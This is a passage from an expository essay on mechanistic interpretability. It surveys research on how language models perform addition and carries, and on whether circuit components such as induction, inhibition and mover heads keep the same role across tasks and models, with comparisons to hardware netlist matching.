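In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that models don't do arithmetic with a single general procedure. They identified the neurons that matter most and sorted them by the inputs or answers that activate them. One neuron in layer 30 responds when the answer is between 4 and 6. It raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", but also those of apparently unrelated numbers such as 948. In their account, each neuron applies a crude rule, and the right answer is the one that gets the most support from the neurons combined. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

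Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and includes a feature (a learned pattern of activity) that responds to a 6 and a 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

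These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic, and its response is also a wave with a period of 10, cut off below some level. The exact path in Claude plays the same role as the short periods in the helix, and the rough path plays the same role as the long periods and the steady coordinate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also argues that a language model can run crude and general mechanisms side by side, so evidence for one does not exclude the other. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* described a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as still open.

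### A test with months and weekdays

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far to connect the waves with particular neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it arranges the names of the months in a circle and could have answered by moving six steps round it.

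The team showed this by copying activations between prompts, but only along the few directions in the residual stream that carry the result. When they copied these from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied them from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. On many of the month questions it got wrong, the model had computed the right total but converted it to the wrong month.

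The addition happens mostly in the MLP of layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its neurons, write most strongly to the directions that represent the sum. Zeroing these 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 produce 0, 2, 2 and 2. The group for 100 could in principle identify any two-digit sum alone, but neighbouring sums are close together on its circle, and the groups with shorter periods separate them. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

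This comes close to reconciling the three accounts, at least for one model. Single neurons look like heuristics, because each responds to a regular set of sums, but together they form a general adder that also works for weekdays and hours. The neurons apply two sets of weights to their inputs and multiply the results. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, many of them receive one number through each set, which is the kind of multiplication that the clock method requires. The description is still incomplete. After the team removed the other neurons, most of the errors that remained involved two large numbers, so the team suspects that it missed some neurons with long periods.

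### A carry that is not a bit

None of these methods carries a 1 from column to column. Llama-3.1-8B reads and writes a number below 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't need to. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time, highest digit first, does have to handle carries, including those from digits it hasn't written yet.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such a case by giving Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They compared the activations in its last layer with a quantity they call the carry potential. It is the total of all the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so at the hundreds digit the potential is

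14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6. This is correct, since the total is 651.

The model's activations change smoothly with the potential instead of jumping from one carry to the next. Mistakes are concentrated where the potential is close to a whole number. If it is 0.98, a small error can push it past 1, and the digit comes out one too high. The team used this pattern to detect and correct some of the model's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from the last layer, so we learn more about the form of the carry than about how the model computes it.

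This is the closest thing to a carry in any of these networks, but a search for a carry chain would miss it. In a ripple-carry adder, each carry is a bit that depends on the previous carry. The model instead seems to estimate each carry directly from all the lower columns, as a number that may fall between 0 and 1.

### What the library entry would have to be

An entry based on wiring is therefore useless for networks. An entry based only on inputs and outputs is too broad, because it matches anything that adds. For addition modulo 113, a program can check all 12,769 pairs, much as it would check a truth table, but a network that had memorised every pair would also pass. The test would have to allow some errors, or it would reject Llama's adder, which is right 95% of the time. Even then, it wouldn't show where in the network the addition happens unless the analyst already knew which activations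 hold the inputs and the sum.

A template with free parameters is more promising. The entry for counters on a chip fixes the counting rule and leaves the logic for reset and enable open. The corresponding entry for modular addition would fix the form of the scores and leave the frequencies open:

score(c) ≈ Σₖ Aₖ(a − b) cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The strength Aₖ is constant for a clock and |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| for a pizza. Combining the tests above gives a procedure for matching it:

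1. Find which frequencies are strong in the weights that connect the neurons to the scores.
2. Fit the formula with those frequencies and measure how much of the variation it explains.
3. Remove each frequency in turn and check that accuracy falls.
4. Remove everything else and check that accuracy holds.

The number of frequencies needs a limit. If a network used every frequency with equal strength, the waves would cancel everywhere except at the correct answer, giving exactly the scores of a perfect lookup table. With no limit, the template would accept the memorised table it is meant to exclude. But a strict limit would wrongly reject some networks. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers use every available frequency, and they are not lookup tables. To accept these, the entry would also have to check that each neuron follows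 a single wave.

This is how the three kinds of entry would probably do on the networks described here:

| Network | Carry chain | Inputs and outputs | Template with free frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza networks | no | yes | yes |
| Networks with non-circular vectors | no | yes | unknown |
| GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B | no | yes, allowing for errors | yes, if adapted to ordinary addition |
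| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | yes, allowing for errors | perhaps for the last digit |
| Qwen3-4B on long numbers | no | yes, allowing for errors | no, it needs an entry for rounded carries |

For ordinary addition, the template would need periods that suit decimal numbers and some way to represent overall size. Even then, Claude's feature for a 6 and a 9 may not fit, because it responds to one combination of digits rather than varying periodically with the sum.

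Researchers also wrote down the template's formula only after they had worked out several networks by hand, and they had trained most of those networks only to add. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues first had to find the layer and directions that carried the sum, using prompts they knew required addition. A program searching an unfamiliar model would have to find the layer and directions itself, much as an analyst has to find a multiplier's boundary before comparing it with a reference design.

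## Whether a matched component does the same job everywhere

A full adder computes the same two functions wherever it sits in a chip, so its label stays true whatever the chip is doing. But an attention head's output depends on everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A head that copies the right token on a test sequence could do something else in ordinary text, or do the same thing without affecting the answer. Researchers test how dependable the labels are by identifying the parts a model uses in one setting and looking for them in another.

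### Two tasks in one model

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. One is the name task about Mary and John, in which the model has to supply the name that the sentence does not repeat. The other is a colour task, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them.

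The team used path patching. This replaces one head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, lets the change reach only a chosen part of the network, and measures the effect on the answer. Working backwards from the final scores, they found a similar procedure in both tasks:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word has occurred before. The word is the repeated name in one task and the object in the question in the other.
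2. Other heads pass this information on. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the next group of heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads indicate which object the question is about.
3. Mover heads copy the token they attend to, which should be the answer.

Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Only the name task relied on the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, while the three content gatherers were used only in the colour task.

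The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The model always named one of the three colours on the list and was right 49.6% of the time. When the team forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

Part of this improvement was inevitable, because the negative mover lowers the score of any token it attends to. Pointing it at the wrong answers raised accuracy to 78.1% by itself. The inhibition heads are better evidence. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task. This suggests that the inhibition heads have the same function in both tasks but receive unhelpful inputs in the second, just as a full adder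 still adds when it is connected to the wrong wires. But the team had to know the right answer to redirect the heads, so the experiment shows what the heads can do in the colour task, even though the model doesn't use them that way on its own.

The overlap is much smaller for less similar tasks. GPT-2 Medium uses a circuit of 18 parts, including MLPs, to give a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. Three of those parts, all induction heads, are also in the circuits for the colour and name tasks, and a fourth, a mover head, is also in the colour circuit. Even a reused head can behave in ways that its label doesn't describe. One mover head is so sensitive to the word "brown" that it causes many of the model's errors on the colour task.

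Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found reuse over a wider range of material. When a prompt includes the fact that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, Llama-3.1-8B gives Tokyo a higher score as the capital of China. For each of 19 kinds of relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best corrects this error. The searches found many of the same heads. A single set of 80, chosen using all the relations together, reversed 1.46 times the damage on average, compared with 1.40 for the sets chosen for one relation. (Values above 1 mean the correction overshoots.) Heads that the separate searches rarely found had almost no effect. But a set chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, so the sets also contain some specialised heads.

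*Interpretability in the Wild*, which first described the name circuit, used a few fixed sentence patterns. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), later work by Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit also works on reworded prompts, but with extra connections. *Causal Localization* warns against assuming either reuse or failure in an untested setting.

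### The same task with different words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed the words. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They tested words from four frequency ranges and a mixture, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To extract a circuit, a program removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly affects the output. Three extractions for each of the five conditions gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

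The team calls the connections that occur under all five conditions the universal core. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attend to the target word, as an induction head should, belong to this core. In every model, previous-token heads are more common in the core than outside it. An analysis of the weights supports the induction label, because the heads with that label read more strongly from earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do.

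This is good evidence that induction heads work on rare and common words alike, but weak evidence that they do the same job in different tasks, because all five conditions test copying. The team also labelled the heads by their attention on the same copying task, so the circuits for that task were likely to include them. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits for different frequency ranges were again interchangeable, but the experiment compared only the circuits and how well they transferred.

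The core is also far from a complete mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping only the core's connections recovers 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding every connection that occurs under at least three of the five conditions closes nearly all of the gap.

### Parts that every task needs

Overlap between two circuits could also mean that both contain parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used two methods to estimate which parts mattered most and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of its examples. They then compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing another task's.

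| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Each table cell gives one number for each method. Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs are stable from one example to the next, but we can learn little about the task from them. Circuits made of neurons are specific to the task but differ greatly between examples.

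In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the methods found 17 parts that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, while the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. Finding that two tasks need the same MLP tells us little, just as it would tell us little to find that two programs use the same arithmetic unit. The two heads that attended to task-relevant words are more interesting because they may be general-purpose components, but the evidence comes from one model and one method.

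These results show that an overlap figure needs a comparison with unrelated tasks, but they don't overturn the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads and found low overlap for the task about years, so parts that every task needs can explain only some of what the name and colour tasks share. Overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one of the methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

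### The same task in three models

The strongest evidence against dependable labels comes from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. In this cross-architecture study, Xu looked for four kinds of head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B (a model that uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token). Xu then replaced the output of each group of heads with its average and measured accuracy on the name task:

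| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing removed | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Change without previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Change without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Change without name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Change without inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models almost always prefer the right name to the wrong one, but each depends most on a different kind of head. The difference for previous-token heads is too large to dismiss. Removing the same heads from Pythia had no effect on its accuracy in the task about years, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference. Heads can therefore be correctly labeled "previous-token" in every model but be essential to a task in only one of them.

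The rest of the table is less clear. Removing five random heads from the same layers of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average, with a spread of 9, so the 17-point loss from removing its name movers could be mostly general damage. Ranking the kinds of head by lost accuracy also exaggerates the differences between models. In OLMoE, removing the inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. Inhibition heads therefore contribute in all three models.

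Xu extended the comparison to four tasks and concluded that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main kind of head with an effect of similar size. This overstates the result, because in a task about which city a person lives in, OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads and lost 32 and 38 points without them. Xu had only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between families might also appear between two separately trained copies of the same model.

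### Heads with several functions

Matches can mislead partly because many heads do more than one thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads into features that are each active on a recognisable kind of text. For each head, the researchers examined the ten features it contributed to most. These ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. The estimate is rough because features that look unrelated could belong to a single, more abstract function.

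The researchers confirmed the result for one head in layer 10. They wrote two sets of texts, one for each task the head appeared to perform, and removed each head in the layer in turn. On both sets, removing this head increased the prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer. Similarly, *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a successor head that also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points".

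A search can select the wrong heads if it matches them on a secondary function. In the task about cities, Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the correct city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads, and attending to the city was a minor part of what they did.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that behaves much like a hardware module with side inputs. When a prompt asks for a country's capital, the head's output raises the scores of words such as "cities". When the prompt asks who makes a product, it raises "companies". Heads like this help the model retrieve the right kind of answer. On average, 73% of such heads for a given task appeared both when the prompt described the task and when it only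 gave examples. The test was lenient, since a head qualified if its top ten words included at least one suitable word in at least a tenth of the prompts.

An engineer can list a module's control wires and prove what the module does under each setting. An attention head receives information about the task in the same vectors as the data, with no separate control wires, so nobody can list all its settings. A new kind of text may always reveal another function. The random-token test for induction heads covers only one kind of input, like testing an arithmetic unit under a single control setting.

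### Backup parts

Ablation is supposed to catch labels that fit a head's behaviour but not its role in the model. It is less reliable when other parts compensate for the ablated head, as they do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

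Xu's experiments on Pythia show how a backup can hide a head's importance. Removing the name movers alone raised accuracy on the name task by 7 points, so they looked useless or slightly harmful. Removing the inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points. If the two effects added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points, but it fell by 53, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. The name movers therefore matter mostly when the inhibition heads are missing.

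An ablation can also understate a part's contribution even when there is no backup. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel some of what the previous layer wrote, and cancels more when that layer writes more. Removing a layer may therefore also remove the correction that would have followed, making the total change smaller than the layer's output would suggest. This pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation researchers have seen there.

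Chips that must survive faults sometimes contain three copies of a circuit feeding a majority gate. Forcing one copy's output to 0 doesn't change the gate's output, just as removing an attention head that has a backup may not change the model's output. But the chip's copies can be identified before anyone disables one, because they compute the same function, run all the time and feed a gate that a matcher can recognise. In a transformer, the backup may normally do something else and take over only part of the lost function, and there is no voting gate to identify it. To find it, researchers have to remove parts in combination. GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs and about 9.4 million groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger.

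### Several explanations for one network

More than one match may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute the XOR of two bits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each subset's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

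A made-up example shows how one set of neurons can have several interpretations. Suppose h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b, and the output is the difference between them, ignoring its sign:

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a gate, an analyst has to decide which of its values count as 1. At least three choices work:

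- If h₁ counts as 1 from 1 upwards and h₂ only at 3, then h₁ is a ∨ b, h₂ is ab, and the output is 1 when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.
- If h₁ counts as 1 only at 3 and h₂ from 1 upwards, the two neurons swap roles.
- If both count as 1 from 2 upwards, h₁ is simply a, h₂ is simply b, and the output neuron computes the whole XOR.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each formula. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, so models that have to do many things may have fewer rival explanations.

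These networks are far simpler than a language model, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in Pythia. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three circuits extracted for the same frequency range. Yet across the five models, a circuit's performance on another extraction's test data was within about 2% of its performance on its own. Connections that appeared under only one condition helped almost as much under the others. Two different circuits may therefore be samples of the same mechanism. The team recommends extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

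Netlist programs also produce competing descriptions when several matches include the same gates. The analyst can choose whichever set covers the most gates or is easiest to read, because a match based on complete truth tables describes its gates correctly. Each wire carries a bit that is a fixed function of the signals at a given cut. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted assign different computations to the same neuron, so choosing the one with the best coverage would not show that it is right. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.
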